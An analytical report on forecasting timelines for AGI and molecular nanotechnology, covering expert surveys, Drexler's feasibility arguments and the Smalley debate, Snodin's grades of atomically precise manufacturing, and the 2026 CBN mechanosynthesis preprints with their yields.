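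The AI Impacts survey, which Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), has the strangest result. Its date for when machines can do every occupation better than people is 69 years later than its date for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Different people answered the two questions, and those asked about whole occupations may have thought of difficulties that "every task" didn't bring to mind.

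Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. A survey can ask for the year by which machines have a 50% chance of reaching a threshold, or for the chance that they will reach it within a given number of years. Sarma and colleagues report that, even with the same definition, framing effects can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is as long as the whole period covered by the two short-timeline claims.

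A median also doesn't show how much probability the respondents gave to early dates. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines a 10% chance of being better than humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. They therefore accepted the weak short-timeline claim and rejected the strong one, for a threshold higher than AGI. They gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037, ten years later.

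All these forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 had seen nothing more capable than GPT-4. Their date for machines better than humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and their date for full automation was 48 years earlier, 2116 instead of 2164. Metaculus forecasts have also moved earlier. If forecasters were making full use of the evidence, they should revise their dates later about as often as earlier, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they have reacted too slowly. This is a reason to expect AGI somewhat before 2047 or 2050, but not to adopt the AI Futures Project's date of 2027, which relies heavily on evidence from one company.

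## Is molecular nanotechnology possible, and would that tell us when?

Few people doubt that AGI is physically possible, because human brains already do the work it would have to do. Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) has no comparable example. Cells contain molecular machines, but nothing in nature is a programmable factory that makes complicated goods out of hard materials. Disputes about when MNT will arrive have therefore often become disputes about whether it is possible. Drexler argued for its possibility in a short paper (1981), a popular book (1986) and a technical book (1992).

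### From proteins to diamond

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, started from the fact that bacteria will make new proteins if someone gives them the right genes. He proposed to go on from there in four stages:

1. Engineers design proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
2. These proteins stick together in solution and form machines, as the more than fifty proteins of a ribosome do.
3. The machines hold reactive molecules in position, so that bonds form at chosen sites.
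4. With this ability, engineers build a second generation of machines from compact solids with strong bonds in all three dimensions. These machines no longer need water or moderate temperatures.

The first stage looked very hard in 1981, because chemists couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler answered that engineers only need to find some proteins that fold predictably, not understand every protein. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible chains of 1,000 amino acids, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. He turned out to be right about protein design, and in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006) he reported that designing and making a new protein took weeks.

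For the later stages, he relied on analogy. Cells already have molecular versions of many machine parts, such as the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail, and a single chemical bond can serve as a bearing. He wrote that anyone who denied his conclusion had to believe that protein design would stay impossible, that proteins couldn't form complex machines, or that protein machines couldn't build the second generation.

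Critics have mostly chosen the last of these, and it is the weakest part of the argument from cells, since no organism has taken the fourth step. Drexler replied that evolution is limited to what it can reach in small steps. Animals haven't evolved wheels or graphite-composite bones, though both are possible. This is a good answer to the claim that nature would have built such machines if they could work, but there is still no example of the fourth step to copy.

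In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler went further, writing that assemblers would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", according to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. He later decided that tiny self-copying assemblers were needlessly complex and inefficient, and instead proposed a desktop "nanofactory", in which fixed machinery passes parts along conveyors and joins them into larger and larger pieces. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he said that the 1986 book had used a less conservative standard of proof than the technical one, and that people often took criticism of one as criticism of the other.

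### Stiff arms in a vacuum

The technical book, *Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992), describes machines that are made of diamond-like solids and work in a vacuum, where stray molecules should not interfere. Heat makes every part of a machine this small shake, so the book has chapters on positional uncertainty, errors and damage, and energy loss.

An arm behaves like a spring, and heat makes its tip wander by a typical distance of √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. An arm four times as stiff therefore wanders half as far. The table gives this distance at room temperature. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so an error of 0.1 nanometres could bring a molecule to the wrong atom.

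| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement | Chance of being over 0.1 nm off in a given direction, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 nm | 12% |
| 5 | 0.029 nm | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.020 nm | 1 in a million |
| 25 | 0.013 nm | 1 in 130 trillion |

This is why Drexler made his arms short and thick. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that Drexler expected mature systems to make one error in 10¹⁵ operations. His smallest assembler, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, could tolerate one in 100 million. At that rate, if each atom took one operation, about four copies in five would have no mistakes. A kilogram of diamond has about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so even at one error in 10¹⁵ it would contain some 50 billion errors. Large products would have to tolerate faults, as Drexler had said in 1981. He had also pointed out that machines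 can check their work. If an arm misplaces one part in 10,000, and an inspection misses one fault in 10,000, only one part in 100 million stays misplaced.

His estimate of speed is also simple arithmetic. If a conveyor moves at ten centimetres a second and carries molecules one nanometre apart, 100 million molecules pass each second. He divided this by 100 to allow for the rest of the factory, leaving a million reactions a second for each device. A metre-sized nanofactory could then make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling.

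In that time each device carries out a billion reactions. If each reaction adds one atom, the factory can contain only about a billion atoms per device, counting the frame, conveyors and cooling. A billion carbon atoms form a cube of diamond less than 200 nanometres wide. A factory with bulkier supports would take proportionally longer to copy itself, but even one a hundred times slower would need little more than a day.

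None of these calculations covers how to make the first arm. Drexler left that out deliberately because he was doing what he calls exploratory engineering, which means working out what physical law allows before anyone has the tools to build it. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes his example of space rockets. Early in the twentieth century, nobody could build a large rocket, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the question were therefore confident that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

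The comparison with rocketry is fair for the strength and vibration of Drexler's machines, which physicists understand well, but less fair for the chemistry. Rocket engineers could test a piece of aluminium, but nobody in 1992 could test whether a diamond-building arm would make the right bond a billion times in a row.

### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley objected to the chemistry in a 2001 article in *Scientific American*. He argued that a reaction involves several atoms at once, so an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each one. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off in the right place.

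Drexler replied in an exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, with an introduction by Baum (*Nanotechnology*, 2003). He wrote that he had never proposed fingers and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them. An assembler would bring whole molecules together, and most of their atoms would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. The tool can also release what it holds if the designer chooses the right reaction. In his illustration, a tool pushes a reactive carbon atom into the workpiece while a double bond still joins the atom to the tool. A quarter turn breaks half of that bond, and a pull breaks the rest.

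Smalley then changed his argument. If assemblers worked like enzymes, he said, they would need water, so they could make little beyond "rock, wood, flesh, and bone". Living things don't make steel or silicon crystals. If assemblers worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that he had meant only a comparison, and that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would move molecules, as water does in a cell, and chemical groups fixed around the reaction site would imitate a solvent's other effects. Chemists already grow diamond and semiconductors from vapour without water. A machine that positioned the molecules could also control where each reaction happens, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart.

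In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but not the desired one. For the desired reaction, all the atoms have to move along a particular path, and an arm controls only a few of their motions. Drexler had said that if one reaction failed, the designer should choose another reaction or another product. Smalley thought the list of reactions reliable enough for this would probably be "very, very short".

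Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked something Drexler never proposed. Smalley was also wrong to treat water as the only medium for precise chemistry. But his doubt about the list was reasonable, and Drexler couldn't remove it with general arguments about positional control. Smalley didn't show that the list was short, either. He claimed that Drexler secretly agreed with him because Drexler hadn't provided a working strategy, which doesn't follow. None of the specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed in its investigation of atomically precise manufacturing suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

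### Heat, surfaces and missing recipes

The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty have made more specific objections. Jones, who writes the blog *Soft Machines*, argues that Drexler's rigid machines would have to resist the molecular motion that cells exploit. Water molecules constantly knock proteins about, and cells use this motion to bring molecules together and to change the shapes of their machines.

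Drexler's supporters reply that rigid machines can resist thermal motion, as the stiffness calculation shows. Machines can also use more energy to keep a mechanism from running backwards. If each step releases twenty times the typical thermal energy, the chance that heat will reverse it is about one in 500 million. The released energy becomes waste heat, which a factory packed with such mechanisms has to remove.

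Jones has a better objection to the route. Open Philanthropy reports that he doubted anyone could complete Drexler's fourth stage, developing hard machines from soft ones. In the 2015 conversation, Drexler described an early machine made of biological molecules that would work in solution with a precision of about a nanometre. It would be too floppy to place small molecules accurately. To reduce its random movement tenfold, engineers would have to make it a hundred times stiffer.

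Drexler expects engineers to move gradually from wet machines to dry ones. Intermediate machines would control where a molecule goes but let random motion turn it the right way round, and engineers would keep using solvents as long as they helped. This is plausible, but according to Open Philanthropy's notes, he hasn't written much about the transition.

Surfaces raise another difficulty. A designer can model a gear cut from a diamond crystal, but the atoms on its surface would lack some of their neighbours and might bond to one another instead, pulling the gear out of shape. The usual proposal is to cap the loose bonds with hydrogen and calculate whether the part stays stable. That works for some surfaces, but designers would have to check it for every part.

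Contamination is harder to prevent by design. In a very good laboratory vacuum, a gas molecule may hit a given spot less than once a week. Even at one hit a week, about 1% of a highly reactive surface would be contaminated within two hours, and a factory would have an enormous number of reactive tools. Drexler's supporters propose sealing the factory and admitting only chosen molecules. They also point out that a factory can tolerate errors if it can replace its parts faster than they fail.

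Moriarty knows these problems from experiments with scanning probe microscopes, and has asked advocates for complete recipes that specify which tool places which molecule at which site, in what order, and what happens when a tool picks up the wrong atom. Calculating one promising reaction isn't enough, because a half-built part also has to keep its shape until the next molecule arrives. He told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials.

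Drexler might accept that, since *Nanosystems* uses far fewer materials than *Engines of Creation* promised. Ralph Merkle and others have used computers to study the reactions that a nanofactory would need. A few reactions may be enough to build a lot, because diamond is a repeating pattern of atoms and a machine could reuse the same reactions. But a factory that copies itself must also make its own motors, tools and control systems, and nobody has published a complete recipe for such a factory.

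### The 2006 review

The US Congress asked whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing, and the National Research Council gave an official opinion in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the government's nanotechnology programme. The committee held a workshop with experts in February 2005 and considered Drexler's kind of manufacturing separately, under the name "site-specific chemistry".

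According to Open Philanthropy's summary of those four pages, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, or their error rates, speed and efficiency. The committee found the work hard to evaluate because it was neither ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, nor ordinary engineering, which designs things people can build fairly soon. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

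Drexler welcomed the report as the first competent judgement in twenty years. He had some reason to be pleased, since Britain's Royal Society had earlier dismissed the idea after citing little more than the letters to Smalley, one paper and the opinion of George Whitesides. But the committee had declined to endorse the numbers that make MNT revolutionary, such as an error rate of one in 10¹⁵. That figure comes from a model, and forecasters should treat it as a hypothesis until somebody measures it.

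### Three grades of feasibility

Some of the disagreement arises because "molecular nanotechnology" covers very different machines. In 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, distinguished three grades of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) and guessed how likely it was that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could achieve each.

| Grade | What it requires | Snodin's guess that it is feasible |
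|---|---|---|
| Core | Nanoscale machines mechanically assemble small molecules into useful, atomically precise products | Certain, because ribosomes do it |
| Complex | Stiff machines do this very fast in a vacuum and feed larger machines, which make products of any size | 50% |
| Consequential | A complex system makes many high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and its own weight of them within three days | 5–25% |

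He reached the last figure by estimating that if complex APM was feasible, consequential APM had a 10–50% chance of being feasible too. For example, the machines might work but wear out too quickly or cost too much to maintain. His standard is still much lower than Drexler's, who expected a factory to make its own weight in hours and thought that raw materials, at about a dollar a kilogram, would be the main cost.

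Snodin called these numbers rough and very unstable, and they are only one researcher's guesses. He guessed 20–70% for a wider class that includes any nanoscale machinery about as capable as consequential APM. He gave some weight to nobody having refuted Drexler despite some attention to the question. That may be weak evidence, because a chemist who decides the scheme won't work has little reason to spend a year proving it.

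The grades make it easier to see how much each argument supports. Cells show that core APM is possible but establish very little about the other two grades. Drexler's calculations support complex APM if the chemistry works. MNT, as defined here, has to be cheap and work in bulk, so it is closest to the consequential grade, which has the least support.

### Why feasibility gives no date

A technology can't be more likely to arrive within ten years than it is to be possible at all. Doubts about feasibility therefore limit the probability we can assign to either short timeline, as the table shows.

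| Chance that MNT is feasible | Chance of arrival within ten years, if feasible, that the weak claim needs | The same for the strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| 25% | 40% | No chance is high enough |
| 50% | 20% | No chance is high enough |
| 70% | 14% | More than 71% |
| 100% | 10% | More than 50% |

Anyone who accepts even the top of Snodin's range for consequential APM must reject the strong claim, even without laboratory results. To accept the weak claim, they would have to believe that engineers have a 40% chance of developing consequential APM within ten years, assuming it is possible.

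The probability that molecular nanotechnology is possible sets only an upper limit on the probability that it arrives soon. If Drexler proved that every part of a nanofactory would work, the first column would rise to 100%, but the factory could still be ten years away or two hundred. Freitas and Merkle, who want to build one, warn readers not to confuse glimpsing the summit with being near it.

Drexler has said much the same. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what advances he would expect by 2010 if MNT got the kind of support that biotechnology had received. Drexler said he could calculate the behaviour of molecular machines, but "I don't know how to do calculations of the rate of progress" of a research programme with a whole series of obstacles to overcome. He still said that fifteen years wouldn't be surprising for major applications, though his physics, even if correct,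 gave no support for that figure.

For other inventions, the wait between theory and working device has varied widely. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the theory of space rockets in 1903, and the first satellite went up in 1957. The nuclear chain reaction took only nine years from Szilard's idea to Fermi's reactor. According to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, engineers knew the principle of the electrical relay in the 1820s and the idea of a programmable mechanical computer soon afterwards, but more than a century passed before anyone built computers from relays. The article attributes the delay to the lack of a good theory of computation, and suggests that models of molecular manufacturing supply the theory this time. A good theory probably saves time, but the rocket pioneers had one and still waited half a century. All these inventions eventually worked,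 so they can't show how often a sound theory never produces a working device.

In his 2003 open letter, Drexler quoted Smalley as saying that when scientists call something impossible, they are probably wrong. In the same quotation, Smalley said that when scientists call something possible, "they're probably underestimating how long it will take."

To get from feasibility to a date, a forecaster would need a list of the remaining steps and estimates of how long each would take and how many people will work on them. *Nanosystems* describes the end product but only sketches the steps toward it. The number of people depends on decisions that can't be predicted from physics, and the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* concedes that the timetable is unpredictable. In 2015 Drexler didn't expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might possibly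 produce them in that time. Nobody organised an effort on that scale, so the following decade didn't test his estimate.

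## How far has laboratory work on molecular nanotechnology come?

In 2026 a Canadian company reported bonding pairs of carbon atoms to chosen spots on a silicon crystal, with a success rate of about 93%. This is mechanosynthesis, and it is the best evidence so far that the chemistry Drexler relied on can work. But the company places one pair at a time, a few degrees above absolute zero, and the largest carbon pattern it has published contains 18 atoms.

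### From loose atoms to chemical bonds

Nearly all of this work uses the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a sharp metal needle about a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage so that electrons cross the gap. The current falls roughly tenfold when the gap widens by a tenth of a nanometre, which makes the instrument sensitive enough to show single atoms. The needle can also push atoms across the surface. IBM arranged xenon atoms on cold nickel this way in 1989, but the atoms only rested on the metal and formed no chemical bonds.

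Researchers then turned to atoms that were chemically bonded. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this work. By 1995 researchers could coat a silicon crystal with hydrogen and knock off chosen hydrogen atoms with electrons from the microscope's needle. If they then let in a gas such as phosphine, its molecules stick only to the bare silicon, so phosphorus atoms end up in the crystal almost exactly where the researchers want them. Physicists have made single-atom transistors and quantum logic gates this way. However, the gas molecules reach the bare silicon by random motion and at random angles, and the method has achieved atomic precision for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

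Some of the people who once wanted to build assemblers have turned to this technique. Zyvex, a start-up that planned in the 1990s to build an assembler, has a successor, Zyvex Labs, that patterns hydrogen on silicon. Zyvex Labs' *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography* reports that in one writing mode, the edges of a pattern can become ragged if the needle moves faster than 400 nanometres a second. At that speed, with lines 0.77 nanometres apart, one needle would take about 10,000 years to cover a square centimetre. The company therefore wants large arrays of needles, each writing its own small area. The US Department of Energy's *Platform technology high throughput atomically precise manufacturing mechatronics* describes a project to build faster positioning machinery and miniature microscopes for the same purpose.

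Philip Moriarty, the physicist who had asked nanotechnology's advocates for complete recipes, led the first serious attempt to place carbon on diamond. In 2008 he won a five-year British public grant of £1.67 million to test reactions that Freitas and Merkle had worked out by computer. The blogger titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* reports that the project ended without placing carbon as planned. Moriarty's group did show that a microscope tip could flip a pair of silicon atoms from one position to another by force alone. One small university team's failure is weak evidence that diamond mechanosynthesis is impossible, but it suggests that a promising calculation can be far from a working experiment.

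### The inverted microscope

A metal needle makes a poor chemical tool because researchers rarely know exactly which atoms are at its end, and those atoms can change during an experiment. Barrera and colleagues solved this by fixing well-understood molecules to the flat surface to serve as needles and building on the end of the moving probe, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

They work for CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on the website of one of its principal scientists, the company began as Nanofactory Corporation, which he joined in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of its papers. The main one is *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, in which Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) place carbon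 as follows:

1. They let a thin vapour of tool molecules settle on a silicon wafer. Each molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it, three legs that bond to the wafer, and a head that points away from the wafer. The head is a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine.
2. They mount a silicon probe opposite the wafer. Heating the probe to 1,200°C gives it a clean, flat end tens of nanometres across, which they coat with hydrogen. This end is the workpiece.
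3. They scan the probe over the wafer. Each upright molecule acts as a needle and produces an image of the workpiece.
4. With voltage pulses, they remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two silicon atoms ready to form new bonds.
5. Away from the building site, they use a higher voltage to remove the iodine from a tool molecule and expose the reactive carbon pair.
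6. They line the molecule up with the site, set the voltage to zero, and move the two surfaces together and apart again. They go 0.05 nanometres closer each time and take an image after each attempt, until the image changes.
7. They move to an unused molecule and use it to inspect the result.

In step 6, the carbon pair bonds to one of the two silicon atoms. When the surfaces separate, they stretch the molecule between them until a bond breaks. If the bond between germanium and carbon breaks, the pair stays on the workpiece, tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom. If the new bond between silicon and carbon breaks instead, the pair stays on the tool, which is the "sticky fingers" problem that Smalley predicted.

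The calculated strengths of the two bonds, 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts, are little help in predicting which will break, and the slightly weaker bond is the one that has to hold. In practice, the intended bond nearly always breaks. A fuller simulation of the reaction agrees with the experiment, but the team published the two together, so it didn't test whether chemists can predict such reactions in advance.

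The team can also extend a carbon pair it has already placed on the surface into a chain of four atoms, by bringing another loaded molecule to the pair so that a carbon–carbon bond forms. It has made two such chains side by side and arranged nine separate pairs in an X. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium.

### Yields and failures

| Step | Attempts | Successes | Yield (95% confidence interval) |
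|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 197 | 184 | 93% (89–96%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 73 | 71 | 97% (91–99%) |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 49 | 45 | 92% (81–97%) |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 32 | 27 | 84% (68–93%) |

Every attempt in the table started from a correct structure, so the chance of completing all four steps without a mistake is the product of the yields, or about 70%. At the overall rate of 327 successes in 351 attempts, a structure that needed 100 steps would be completed without a mistake about once in 1,200 tries.

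Of the 24 failures, nine pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface by mistake, and eleven left unexplained features that each appeared only once. An error rate of 7% is about seven million times higher than Drexler's smallest assembler could tolerate. The comparison is harsh on such early work, because the team can inspect each result and might learn to repair its mistakes. Still, it would take about 300 million attempts without a failure to show that a process was as reliable as that assembler requires.

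The prepared surface accounts for much of the success. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the other attempts, it pulled out a silicon atom. Because the results were so unpredictable, the team could aim for a particular structure for only about five steps in a row.

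Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced its germanium atom with a carbon atom, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is much more convenient to work at. Even with 163 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be nearly 2%. They used the tool to remove about ten atoms in an L shape. In another pattern, they picked up a loose silicon atom that an earlier step had left behind, which is a simple form of error correction.

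These yields don't reflect all of the difficulty. The team first has to find suitable molecules, because many don't land upright. It also prepares the sites for carbon with voltage pulses, so only part of the process is mechanical. When Barrera and colleagues removed hydrogen mechanically, they took off a single atom in 27 of 28 trials, but it was the intended atom in only 20. In the remaining trial, the tool broke and the next approach stripped a large patch of hydrogen from the workpiece.

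### One company's preprints

All three papers are preprints, which the company released without waiting for peer review. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) still described the main one as "pre-publication" in July. A company scientist presented the method at a Canadian physics congress in June in a fifteen-minute talk, *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), but such a talk does not replace peer review. Blue and colleagues got comments by asking Microsoft's Copilot to imitate the reviewers they expected.

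No other laboratory seems to have repeated the work. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a detailed and sympathetic account for people interested in cryonics, lists independent replication among the open questions. Repeating the work would be hard because the team uses custom-built microscopes and molecules that few chemists have made. Blue and colleagues keep their underlying data private as the company's intellectual property, though they invite reasonable requests from academics. All the authors work or have worked for the company, which has filed patents and hopes to sell the technology.

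There is also some doubt about exactly what the team has made. It can't chemically analyse a structure of a few atoms, so it compares the microscope image with a simulated image of the expected structure. The images of single pairs match well. For the four-atom chain, the simulated image has a dark line that the real image lacks, which the team attributes to limited resolution. Cowie and colleagues also cite a separate experiment that produced the same carbon pairs from acetylene, but that evidence comes from an unpublished manuscript by their own colleagues.

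Even so, the main result is probably right, because the team saw the same changes in its tools and surfaces across hundreds of attempts and published its failures. An outside group should still confirm the yields before anyone uses them in a forecast.

### What the experiments settle

If the results hold up, Smalley was wrong to think that a tool couldn't release a carbon fragment where its user wanted it. It seems fair to conclude, as Biostasis does, that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems, at least in these limited systems. Smalley's later doubt, that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, is still reasonable. The company's list consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair on silicon and adding another pair to it. According to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), the team has also made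 a molecule that carries a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, but showing that the molecule delivers them is harder than making it.

The experiments don't yet show that anyone can build a solid object. The four-atom chain is a polyyne, a string of carbon atoms with alternating single and triple bonds, and both its ends are attached to the silicon. In diamond, by contrast, each carbon atom has single bonds to four neighbours in three dimensions. Nobody has joined polyyne chains to one another in this way or built a second layer on top of them. The company hasn't reported any moving part made this way, let alone a machine that makes another machine.

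A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and the successful attempts in the table placed 654 in total. Cowie and colleagues give no placement rate in the main text. Each placement takes several images, and a microscope often needs minutes to make one image, so one pair of atoms a minute is a generous guess. The table compares this rate with the million operations a second that Drexler expected of each device in a nanofactory, assuming that each operation places two atoms.

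| | Operations per device | Time for one device to place a gram | Devices needed to place a gram a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope (a generous guess) | One a minute | 50 million billion years | 17 billion billion |
| Drexler's nanofactory | One million a second | 800 million years | 290 billion |

Even if engineers made the microscope 60 million times faster, they would still need hundreds of billions of microscopes, which is why Drexler's plan depended on machines that make machines. Each tool molecule also weighs about twenty times as much as the carbon pair it delivers and is used up after one delivery, so placing a gram of carbon would take about 20 grams of tool molecules unless someone learned to reload them.

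Engineers may be able to automate the microscope fairly soon. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Automation could raise the rate well above one pair a minute, but it wouldn't supply the billions of machines.

### Proteins and DNA

Chemists can already make molecular machines in enormous numbers in solution. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecular ring that travels along a thread, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them together. About 10¹⁸ of these machines working at once produced milligrams of the product. But each machine took hours to add each amino acid and could make only one short, flexible chain before it fell off the end of its thread.

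This is close to the route Drexler proposed in 1981, and engineers have gone furthest with its first stage. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, and his laboratory has made some that assemble into cages, rings and an axle inside a rotor. DNA is easier to design with, because its strands pair by simple rules. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape, a method called DNA origami. In 2018 a group in Munich used DNA to build an arm that an electric field could swing to a chosen position in milliseconds.

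Recent work has mostly made such structures bigger and easier to produce. MNT Weekly Delta (2026), a newsletter, reports that researchers in Texas have found design rules for folding DNA origami faster and with higher yields. Others have written software for designing structures about a thousandth of a millimetre across, made of many interlocking DNA pieces. These advances are useful for manufacturing, but the structures are still too flexible to hold a small molecule in place to within a tenth of a nanometre.

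CBN's microscope places atoms precisely but can't be copied cheaply, while chemists can make DNA and protein machines by the billion but can't use them to place atoms in a hard solid. In an online discussion started by gene-h (2026), *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*, a commenter using the name of Jeremy Barton, one of the company's co-authors, wrote that the next step would need "LOTS of manipulators". The commenter suggested using proteins, DNA and tiny electronic devices to build crude manipulators, then using those to build better ones. Nobody has yet shown that a crude manipulator can build a better one, which was also the weakest step in Drexler's original argument.

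### Why it has taken so long

Drexler's supporters often blame a lack of money, with some justification. Moriarty's grant was tiny compared with the $45 billion the American government has spent on nanotechnology in the broad sense. CBN had much more support. In *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, the blogger Brian Wang reports a $40 million contribution from the Canadian government and a large investment by the parent company. His figures are rough, since he took this part of the article from an AI summary and also mentions a lower total of $30.6 million. He is also an early investor. Still, a team of about fifty people succeeded at something close to what a small university group had failed to do.

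The comparison is imperfect because CBN worked on silicon, whose surface physicists understand much better than diamond's. The company's history also supports the view that the science is hard. The first published carbon placement came about 18 years after Nanofactory Corporation was hiring scientists. Before the team learned to heat its silicon probes, it tried to shape them inside the microscope. Barrera and colleagues say that getting one good crystalline tip this way took from a few hours to a month. More money can pay for more attempts, but it doesn't always help a team work out which method to try.

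The lack of early products may explain much of the shortage of money. AI companies could sell chatbots long before they had AGI, and used the revenue to build better models. A microscope that places one carbon pair a minute, running nonstop, places about a million atoms a year, so its owner would have to charge about a dollar per atom to earn a million dollars. Only something like a quantum device, whose value depends on a handful of atoms, could justify that price. Wang says the bank-note company first wanted unforgeable security features for documents, which might also need very few atoms.

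If money were the only obstacle, a large new programme could bring molecular nanotechnology much sooner. But no government or company has announced one on anything like the scale of work on AI. The Canadian work also suggests that even a well-funded team can spend many years on a single early step.

### What the results do to the dates

Snodin, who distinguished the three grades of feasibility, gave the most careful dated estimates in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* (2022). They are for a technology much like his consequential grade. His median arrival date was 2110, assuming the technology is feasible at all. He put the chance of its arriving by 2040 at 4–5%, or 1–2% without help from transformative AI.

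The 2026 results should raise the lower figure by an amount that depends on how surprising they were. If molecular nanotechnology were going to arrive by 2040 without AI's help, somebody would very probably have placed carbon by now, so the table assumes a 90% chance of seeing such results in that case. It starts from 1.5%, the middle of Snodin's range, and shows how the updated probability changes with the chance of seeing the same results if the technology were further off or impossible.

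| Chance of such results if MNT doesn't arrive by 2040 | New chance of MNT by 2040 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 12% |

The last row is hard to defend. CBN had been working on the problem for years and already had public funding when Snodin wrote. Controlled placement is also one of the first steps toward a factory, so even if the factory arrives in 2110, controlled placement should happen decades earlier. A figure between 30% and 60% seems more reasonable and gives a 2–4% chance by 2040. The weak short-timeline claim concerns 2036, and the chance by then must be lower.

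Even if the carbon results and every later step came twenty years earlier than he expected, his median would only move up to 2090.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable forecast since the results came out. Wang estimates that the company has met 60–70% of the early requirements in its inventors' plan for a molecular workstation, but Wang is an investor, and the estimate covers only the first phase and includes no date for the last. In the discussion that gene-h started, one commenter thought any practical use was more than a decade away, while Barton wrote only that "things are accelerating".

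The other three percentage points in Snodin's forecast came from the possibility that transformative AI would develop the technology. The carbon results provide much less evidence about that possibility, because an AI capable of designing a nanofactory might not need to build on CBN's work.

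## Would AGI bring molecular nanotechnology soon after it?

Most of the 4–5% chance Snodin gives MNT by 2040 depends on transformative AI, and he later explained that the rest depends mainly on very powerful AI that falls short of transformative. Anyone who expects AGI soon therefore has a reason to expect MNT sooner, even if no laboratory is close to building it.

### Which was supposed to come first

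Nanotechnology's advocates once expected nanotechnology to advance AI. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler thought assemblers would build computers so small and fast that machines could think far faster than brains. The Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* describes each technology speeding up the other. Nanofactories would make computers thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper, and AI running on them would design new products thousands of times faster than human engineers could.

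AI companies trained their models on conventional chips instead of waiting for these computers, and built larger data centres when they needed more computing power. Better computers would still help, but people can now forecast AGI without assuming anything about MNT, though many forecasts of MNT now rely on an assumption about AGI.

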